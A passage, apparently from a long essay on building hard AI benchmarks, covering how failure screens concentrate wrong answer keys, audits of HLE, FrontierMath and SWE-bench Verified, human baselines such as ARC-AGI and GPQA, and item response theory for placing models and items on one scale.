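If 50 items in a pool of 1,000 (5%) have wrong keys, and screening keeps only the items that models fail, most of those 50 will survive. The models fail 95% of them and happen to give the stored answer to the rest, so 47.5 survive on average. If the models also fail 20% of the 950 sound items, 190 of those survive. The fraction of the pool that survives, f, is then 0.2375, and the fraction of survivors with wrong keys, θ, is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375, or 20%. If better models do the screening and fail only 5% of the sound items, 47.5 sound items survive alongside the 47.5 wrongly keyed ones, so half of the surviving items have wrong keys.

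The builder made no extra mistakes in the second case. The better models removed more of the sound items but no more of the broken ones. The screen multiplies the odds that an item is broken by c/s, where s is the share of sound items that survive. This is a likelihood ratio like the earlier ones, with the models' failure as the evidence. The odds start at 1 to 19. A ratio of 4.75 (0.95/0.20) raises them to 1 to 4, and a ratio of 19 (0.95/0.05) makes them even.

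A screen does little damage if the pool is already very hard. If the models fail 90% of the sound items, the share of wrong keys rises only from 5% to 5.3%. The effect on HLE was probably larger, since 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the screen, which suggests that the models failed roughly 19% of the sound items. Even if every item with a wrong key passed, the screen could have multiplied the share of wrong keys by at most about five. If 3% of the submissions had wrong keys, up to 16% of those that passed could have had them. This bound is rough because the 70,000 attempts include repeated tries at the same question and human reviewers later rejected many of the items that passed.

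The same arithmetic applies when people do the screening, for example when a builder keeps only the items that nobody in a test group solved. If a group of specialists leaves 95% of the wrongly keyed items unsolved but only 1% of the sound ones, 83% of the items kept are wrongly keyed, and those errors would be the main reason people cannot solve the test.

### A measurement on images

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each with one of 1,000 labels. People have relabelled the whole set twice, so Guo could run a screen using the original labels, then check the surviving images against the new labels to count how many had been mislabelled. The screens used 103 publicly available classifiers, which are programs that label images.

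Of the original ImageNet labels, 11.1% were wrong according to the relabelling that Guo treats as primary. Among the images that one common classifier got wrong, 28% were mislabelled. The 66 classifiers in the main group were all trained on ImageNet's own labels, and all of them misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of these images, 61% had wrong labels, or 69% according to the other relabelling.

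Another 26% of the surviving images were poor tests because they showed several objects, so a classifier could correctly name one and still get no credit, even though the stored label was also correct. Only 11% were the hard images a benchmark builder wants, with a correct label and a single object that no classifier could name. Giving the classifiers more attempts didn't help separate these from the mislabelled images. When Guo tried eight new random views of each image, the classifiers produced the stored label just 0.7% of the time.

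Putting these figures into the formula shows that c can be well below 1. About 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest screen, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Most wrong labels were removed because at least one of the 66 classifiers made the same mistake, perhaps after learning from labels with similar mistakes. Wrong labels were still about twelve times as likely as correct ones to survive.

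One exception is the published benchmark ImageNet-A, which consists of natural images that a classifier got wrong. Guo found wrong labels on only 10% of a sample, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The most likely explanation is that its builders had people pick out clear images of single objects after the screen. They had also let the classifier choose among only 200 labels. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet, 24% of the images that passed the screen had wrong labels, far below the 60% that the general trend predicted but well above the 6.5% in the pool. The restriction therefore explains only part of the exception. The 10% figure is uncertain because it relies on a single annotator, who could not decide on 60 of the 200 images.

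All of this evidence comes from images, and the percentages don't carry over to written exams, or even reliably to other images. On a newer set collected in the same way as ImageNet, Guo's fitted curve predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 67%. The formula only involves counting, so it holds for any pool, but c and f have to come from that pool. Guo's closest data to text was a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. For 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that six models all failed, that share rose to 66%. Such disagreement suggests that the official answer may be wrong, but doesn't prove it.

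### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Written exams are harder to audit than tests based on photographs, because checking a chemistry answer takes a chemist. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI to compare HLE's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

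The exam's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% when they counted every question on which even one expert disagreed, and they think this way of counting explains most of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer key.

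This is a good reason not to treat every objection as an error. The organisers' other replies are weaker. They say that some questions come from a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check against the literature. If so, nobody else can confirm the key, yet the same paper describes every answer as "easily verifiable". They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, whereas outside reviewers looked for an answer that was correct in its own right. A specialist who knows enough to reject all the options could then lose the point.

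*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and internal experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

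More than 668 of HLE's questions were usable, because many of the revisions were to the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The table gives results on the text-only questions. Its last two columns cover only those whose wording or final answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
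| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the changed questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the exam, and the gains of most other models give a similar share. So around a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect a score, which is closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the organisers' 15.4%.

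Every model in the table also did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Going by the formula, this may be because an easy question with a wrong key passes a failure screen as readily as a hard one, and correcting the key reveals that it was easy. But the repairs may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues used models to look for errors and suggest corrections, and changing a key towards the models' usual answer will raise their scores even if the old key was right. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, although other companies' models gained at least as much on average. The order of the models barely changed, so the errors lowered the scores more than they distorted the ranking.

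### Errors in FrontierMath

A benchmark can contain broken items even after experts have checked it. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

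Epoch AI released the corrected set a month later, on 12 June, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Every score on the old version had therefore relied on a key with many faults. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Scores from the two versions can't establish that increase by themselves, because an unchanged model would probably also score higher once its correct answers counted.

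These errors remained until models became good enough to help find them. Because weak models are usually wrong, their disagreement with the answer key is little evidence of an error, and only a strong model's disagreement is a good reason to recheck it. This is a problem for a human-proof benchmark, whose key may be least reliable while few people can check it and models are still too weak to help.

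### Puzzles with no solution

A correct checking program doesn't guarantee sound items either. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make harder step by step. In one puzzle, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The researchers increased N until the models' accuracy fell to zero.

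The river-crossing puzzle has no solution when the boat holds three and N is more than five. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the test included such cases and counted them as failures. The marking program checked whether a list of moves obeyed the rules and got everyone across, but it could not detect that no such list existed, so a perfect reasoner would have scored zero on these cases.

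The mistake doesn't overturn Apple's result for this puzzle, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed long before the puzzles became impossible. It already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The impossible cases added no evidence, because able and unable models would both score zero on them, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Lawsen writes that the models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but doesn't report how often this happened. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable cases, which is the right way to fix the mistake.

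A river-crossing puzzle with six pairs has twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so it has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 positions. A computer can search them all almost instantly and confirm that there is no way to get everyone across. Most academic exam questions can't be checked by this kind of search.

### The highest honest score

Broken items put a ceiling on a perfect solver's score. If a share θ of a test's items have wrong keys, someone who answers every question correctly will score 1 − θ. If 15.4% of HLE's keys were wrong, the ceiling would be 84.6%, and if a quarter were wrong, it would be 75%. The true ceiling may be higher than either figure, since experts can disagree with a key that is right. HLE's organisers call this limit a "noise ceiling" and planned a regularly updated version for when models begin to reach it. The ceiling also applies to people, so the unsupported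 claim that experts average over 90% on HLE is even less plausible if independent experts dispute about 15% of its answers.

A score higher than the share of items with correct keys suggests that the model has seen the answers. Suppose 16 of 100 items have wrong keys and a model scores 90. Even if it solved all 84 sound items, it must also have matched the wrong key on at least six others. If the key is 12 and the true answer is 14, a model that solves the problem will rarely answer 12. But the model might have made the same mistake as the item's author, perhaps learned from the same textbook, or the audit might have overestimated the number of wrong keys.

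One example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects and grades a model's code with hidden tests. People can do this kind of work, so the benchmark isn't human-proof, but its faults are unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

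OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release.

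About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so an honest programmer could expect to score at most about 84%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress may have slowed partly because few solvable tasks were left. The 84% estimate assumes that the tasks OpenAI didn't audit are sound. Some of them may have tests that accept bad code, which raises scores and is seldom found by auditing failures.

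The best score was still below the ceiling, so the total alone would not have revealed a leak. The evidence came from individual tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over those six months. One of them had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. In further tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions. A builder who knows which items are broken can look for leaks like these long before any model reaches the ceiling.

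### Repairs and their cost

The best way to check an answer key is to have a second specialist solve the item without seeing the key. If both specialists arrive at the same unusual number, it is probably right. For a test like FrontierMath, with 338 problems, having two people solve each problem would take 6,760 hours if a problem took ten hours on average, or nearly four years of full-time work. For a narrow topic there may be only a few suitable people, some of whom know the author. The second specialist will also usually fail to solve a human-proof item, which leaves the key unconfirmed.

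Builders can save effort by first checking the items that every model fails, since wrong answer keys are more common among them. If ten models give ten different answers to such an item, it may well be hard, but if they all give the same answer, the key or the wording is more likely to be at fault. Models can share a misconception, so a specialist still has to decide whether the item is broken.

Using models as the judges saves more time but needs its own checks. Guo asked two models to find wrong labels and counted only those that both reported. On ImageNet images that remained after a screen, the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 that a human annotator identified. A builder would therefore have to test the judges against people on the same kind of item, which again requires people who can solve it.

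HLE's organisers invited the public to report errors, which spread the work of finding mistakes, but they still had to verify every report, sometimes with the question's author. The public is also likely to find errors mainly in popular subjects, and a question that only a few people understand may never be checked by a second person.

Dropping every doubtful item is simpler, but it can leave very little of the test. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. According to both relabellings, 444 of them showed only the labelled object. Classifiers not used in the screening scored 22% on the full set and 44% on these 444. The cleaned test was still hard, but it had lost 92% of its items.

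The items that builders can't confirm also tend to differ from the rest in subject and difficulty. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle a dispute, and many of the 689 uncertain questions come from other fields. Epoch AI removed 14% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but less than 2% of the rest. A builder who keeps only the items people can check will tend to lose the hardest ones first, and a human-proof benchmark depends on those.

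## Measuring people on a test that most of them fail

Even when every answer key is right, nobody can call a test human-proof until people have taken it. Their score depends on who they are, how much time, help and pay they get, how many tries they have, and how their results are combined. If ten people each solve only one of ten items, and no two solve the same one, the average score and the best individual score are both 10%. The pooled human score, which is the share of items that at least one person solved, is 100%.

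### What a baseline should report

Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also report the time allowed and the time used, the tools, the pay, and the score with a margin of error. They must disclose any difference between the people's test and the model's, for example if experts answered only the questions in their own field.

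These details matter because a rushed or badly motivated group produces a low baseline, which makes the model look better than it is. Few builders report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

Some recent baselines measure people who are allowed to use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build software agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system they were compared with ran on the same model. The comparison can therefore help show whether a person adds anything to the model, but it can't show what people can do alone.

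*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, has a much stronger baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could use a model to write code but not to design experiments. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline".

A human baseline that uses the best attempt in a group rises as the group grows, even if nobody in it improves. The better of two experts picked at random is, on average, at about the 67th percentile of their field, and the best of ten is at about the 91st. A model that scores below this baseline may still be better than the typical expert.

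### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI faced most of these choices in 2025, when it held a competition at MIT to find a human baseline for FrontierMath. About forty people, a mix of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

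Seven problems were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI chose to suit the experts taking part. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one point for each general problem, and a bonus point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150.

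Teams generally solved 13% to 26% of the problems, with an average of 19% and a pooled score of about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so the comparison is out of date, but the human results are still worth studying.

The model solved five of the 23 problems, and the average team solved about 4.4. With so few problems, chance alone would easily produce a difference this small, and Epoch AI called the two roughly equal. Every problem the model solved was also solved by at least one of the eight teams.

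The pooled score suggests that the teams tended to solve the same problems. If the problems were equally hard and each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each one, all eight teams would fail a given problem with probability 0.81⁸, or about 19%. The pooled score would then be about 81%, or nearly nineteen problems, but the teams together solved only eight.

The teams gave about 35 correct answers in total (8 × 4.4), all to the same eight problems. On average, more than half the teams solved each of those eight, and nobody solved any of the other fifteen, so hardly any problem had a solve rate near the 19% average.

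It is less clear what made the fifteen so hard. Teams had less than twelve minutes per problem, or about fifty minutes of one member's time if the members split up. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a suitable researcher several hours, so teams may never have seriously tried some of the fifteen. Others may have had wrong answers in the key, since Epoch AI later found errors in the benchmark.

Epoch AI put the fair human baseline for the competition somewhere between 20% and 30%, above the teams' average of 19% and below their pooled score of 35%. The average probably understates what a fully qualified team could do, because no team had an expert in all four advanced subjects. The pooled score gives people up to eight chances at each problem and the model only one. It would be cleaner to compare the pooled score of eight teams with the pooled score of eight runs of the model.

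The competition also had a larger share of its problems in the hardest of three tiers (70%) than the full benchmark did (40%). Epoch AI therefore calculated results for each tier separately and weighted them by the tier's share of the full benchmark.

| | Competition | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| Pooled teams | about 35% | about 52% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |

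Epoch AI used this reweighting to estimate that the human baseline on FrontierMath is 30% to 50%. But it doubted the method because o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, about half of what the reweighting predicts for it. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tiers.

Another weakness is the small number of problems. The middle tier makes up 40% of the full benchmark but only three problems, or 13%, of the competition. Each of those three is worth 13 points of the reweighted score, so a team that solved one more would move from 30% to 43%. The range of 30% to 50% is a reasonable guess, but the competition was too small to measure it.

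### When "100%" means two people

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, shows how a pooled score can look like an ordinary one. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table listed a "human panel" at 100%, far above every AI system.

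The 100% figure means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. No person scored 100%. The same table gives an average of 60%, but the chart of solvers in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) suggests a lower average. About 4.8 people solved the average task in the 120-task set used for the public leaderboard, which makes average performance about 53% or less.

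The two-person rule also lets in some tasks that few people can solve. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people try it. The chance that nobody succeeds is (8/9)⁹, about 35%, and the chance of exactly one success is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, about 39%. The remaining 26% of the time, two or more people succeed and the task passes. A benchmark made up entirely of such tasks could still have a reported human panel score of 100%, although the average person would score about 11%.

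ARC Prize sensibly adopted the rule to guarantee that every task was humanly possible, which two successes show however many people failed. It gave people two attempts to match AI systems, which get two because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and a second guess offers some protection against mistakes in the data. Requiring two successes also helps check the answer key, because two strangers are unlikely to produce the same large grid as the task's author unless they have found the same pattern.

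ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that the tasks that failed the test were "considered too challenging" and might one day form a harder benchmark. That benchmark would be nearly human-proof, but it would also include any badly made tasks that had failed the test.

The 53% average is also flawed, and it would probably have been higher if participants had been required to stay with each task. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a task after six seconds counted as a failure. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Anyone who wanted to earn the most would have skipped the hard tasks and looked for easy ones.

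In December 2026 the winning entry in ARC Prize's annual competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). This is 8.75 points below the panel's 100% but far above the average person's score. The comparison with the average is fair because ARC Prize had matched its sets of tasks for human difficulty. The entry cannot be compared with the best individual, because each of the 407 participants tried only about 33 of the study's 1,848 grids.

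### A human reference for ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 needed a different kind of baseline, because the score depends on how few actions a player takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. This time, an attempt counted only if the player took more than 30 actions. ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they misread the $5 bonus.

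For each level, ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human reference. It divides this reference by the number of actions the model used, then squares the result to get the model's score for the level. If the reference is 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25%.

ARC Prize no longer uses the second-best player as the reference. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one game a lucky early choice could make the shortest route possible, so a strict reference rewarded luck. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

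Even the median is a demanding reference, since it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize published results for its 25 public games, which it describes as easier than the private ones. People finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, so a typical member of the public fails more often than not, even though every game is solvable by humans. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another, so the reference for that game's last level comes from just those two.

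A model that scores 100% has therefore done at least about as well as the median person who finished, which is better than most people manage. Each game's score is capped at 100%, so a model that needs far fewer actions than the reference player gets the same score as one that only matches that player. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's software.

### Experts and skilled non-experts

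Two groups of people took GPQA, which made it possible to separate missing knowledge from bad questions. The benchmark has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled non-experts got only 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

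Random guessing would score 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know an answer, a score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and 65% means they knew about 53%. The non-experts' low score shows that searching the web was rarely enough. The experts' score shows that many of the questions are answerable and that the answer keys are probably right. If only one group had been tested and had scored 34%, it would have been unclear whether the questions were hard or flawed.

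Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. This is a good way to remove faulty questions, but it makes those experts' accuracy useless as a baseline, because they would score 100% if the rule were applied strictly. labindex, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists their accuracy as 81.3%, so the selection was probably somewhat looser.

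Selecting questions that experts got right inflates those experts' scores, whereas a failure screen lowers the scores of the people it tests. Some of the right answers were lucky, and new experts won't have the same luck on the same questions. OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates in 2024, and they scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. The new group may also have been less able or less motivated. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) doesn't give the number of experts, their time limit or their pay, all of which McCaslin and colleagues would require.

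OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, which made it the first model to beat the recruited experts. If OpenAI had used the 81.3% baseline, it would have reported that o1 was still behind. OpenAI added that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a person with a doctorate in every respect. Labindex lists the best models of June 2026 at about 94%, above both baselines, so they are better than typical specialists at answering questions of this kind.

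### When nobody succeeds

On the hardest items the human score is zero, and the number of people who tried becomes the most important figure. If a share p of some population can solve an item, the chance that n randomly chosen members all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

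(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05. So np is about 3, and the upper limit is about 3/n.

| People or teams who tried and failed | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 31% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

If 300 random adults all fail an item, as many as 1% of adults might still be able to solve it. In a country with 100 million adults, that would be a million people. Showing that fewer than one adult in a million can solve an item would take about three million random adults all failing it, so no builder will ever show this by random sampling.

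For each of the fifteen problems that nobody solved at MIT, the upper limit on the share of similar teams that could solve it is 31%. That limit applies only to a problem picked before the results were known. If every team had had a 19% chance of solving each of the 23 problems, about four would still have gone unsolved. A benchmark builder who selects the unsolved problems afterwards will therefore include some that went unsolved by chance.

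The limit also holds only if everyone counted in n made a real attempt. If all eight teams ran out of time before reaching a problem, n is zero for that problem, and their failure to solve it is no evidence of its difficulty. The limit applies only to people like those who took the test, working under the same conditions. For example, three hundred failures by random adults are no evidence of how topologists would do, or how the same adults would do with a month to study.

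Testing the people most likely to succeed is more practical. Suppose a narrow field has only 30 specialists, and 20 of them, chosen at random, try an item and fail. If three of the 30 could solve it, the chance of missing all three would be about 3%, so probably no more than two of the remaining ten can. These 20 failures are stronger evidence that people cannot solve the item than thousands of failures among the general public would be. Specialists who volunteer are not a random sample, though, and the one person who has worked on exactly this problem may be too busy to take part.

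### Tests that people pass

Some builders avoid this difficulty by writing tests that people find easy. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions, and requires no more than high-school knowledge. It reports a human baseline of 83.7%, set by nine people without specialist training. The team used to say on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim.

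The nine people averaged 1.8 points more than the model, but a different nine could easily have scored below it. If individual scores typically differed from the average by ten points, the average of nine people would have a standard error of 3.3 points.

Kelly and colleagues took more care with Humanity's First Exam. For each question, four people who had not written or reviewed it worked at their own pace with pen and paper, without calculators, web search or AI. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time across 315 candidate questions. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and an audit removed many more. The same people were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 questions that remained.

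Much of that rise could be luck. If each person had an 80.3% chance of solving every candidate question, keeping only the questions that at least three people solved would have raised the measured accuracy to about 88%, even though those questions were no easier than the rest. A new group would probably score less than 90.8%. The baseline also covers only a quarter of the exam, because people answered the original questions but not the three variants of each.

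The best models, which score 96% to 98% on single attempts, appear to make fewer slips than the average person working with pen and paper. This is a real advantage that an easy test can measure. The reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person's own mistake rather than a fault in the question. In one case, three of four people missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

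An easy test can't show that a model exceeds human ability, because people can solve everything on it. A careful person who double-checked each answer might score as high as the best model. The test gives clearer evidence when a model fails. If nearly everyone can count the mugs in a picture and a model repeatedly can't, the model is worse than the typical person at that task, even if it is good at mathematics.

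Easy questions are also a poor guide to how models will do on hard ones, since people and models don't find the same things difficult. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 categories of question and found that models tended to do worse where people did better (a rank correlation of −0.64). People were weakest at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. The builders had selected the questions to make models fail, which may exaggerate the pattern. Still, a builder can't assume that questions people find harder will also be harder for models.

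## Placing items on a scale above human performance

Two items that nobody solves both have a human score of zero, even if one is slightly too hard for the best specialist and the other is far harder. Telling them apart requires a difficulty scale that extends beyond the items people can solve. Most attempts to build one start from item response theory, a statistical method that test developers created to compare students who had taken different exams.

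### Item response theory

The theory gives each person an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, in the same units. The chance that the person solves the item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving the item is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If a is 1, someone one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and someone one unit below solves it 27% of the time. If a is 3, those figures are 95% and 5%. A program estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination by finding the values that best fit the record of who solved what.

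An item's information is how much a response to it helps to estimate a person's ability. It equals a²P(1 − P), which is the p(1 − p) measure used earlier for failure screens, multiplied by a². An item that a person solves once in 1,000 attempts gives about 1/250 as much information as one they solve half the time (0.001a² against 0.25a²). The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If a is 1, sixteen items that a person solves half the time give a standard error of half a unit. Reaching the same standard error would take about 4,000 items that the person solves once in 1,000 attempts.

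The factor of 250 assumes that everyone in the group is equally able. In a real population, the people who solve a 1-in-1,000 item are mostly among the most able, so a typical person's chance of solving it is less than 1 in 1,000, and the item gives even less information about that person.

If nobody solves an item, the data set no upper limit on its difficulty, b. Raising b always makes the failures more likely, so the best-fitting value is infinite. The failures give only a lower limit, which depends on the item's discrimination, a. If 300 people with an ability of 0 all fail, their chance of success could still be as high as 1%. The lower limit on b is then 4.6 if a is 1 but only 1.5 if a is 3, and nobody can estimate a without some successes. Human data can therefore locate an item only if somebody has solved it. Placing harder items requires successes from another source, most obviously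 AI models.

### Linking tests through shared models

Two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale if a third model took both tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard test. If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of 88% puts a model two units above the test's difficulty. If A is at 0, B is at 2 and C is at 4. The formula then predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test, which it never took.

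*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Results on individual questions are often unavailable, so the paper treated each benchmark as a single item and used a model's score in place of P. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curves explained an average of 71% of the variation between models.

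The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same idea. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The page gives an example of why slopes matter: WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The index is useful for tracking progress, and Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year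 since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test but warns that its absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". An IQ of 130 is meaningful because the test's developers measured a sample of people and set their average at 100. The ECI includes no human scores, so a model that scores 150 could be better or worse than a typical specialist. A benchmark's difficulty on this scale likewise reflects how hard it is for models, regardless of how hard people find it.

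The spacing of the scale is also open to dispute. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, replies that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. There is good reason for this view in the formula itself. If every ability θ becomes T = exp(θ) and every difficulty b becomes B = exp(b), the chance of success can be written as Tᵃ/(Tᵃ + Bᵃ). This predicts exactly the same scores, but steps that were equal on the old scale now grow larger as ability rises. The scores are evidence for the order of the models, but the equal spacing comes from the choice of formula. Such a scale therefore cannot show that one model is twice as far above people as another.

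Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these difficulties, because nearly all the models score close to zero, where the curve is almost flat. Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.5 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 4.4 if its slope is 2, but about 3.5 if its slope is 4. Until better models reach the steep part of the curve, these two possibilities are hard to distinguish, and any difficulty well above the best model's ability is an extrapolation.

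### Adding people to the models' scale

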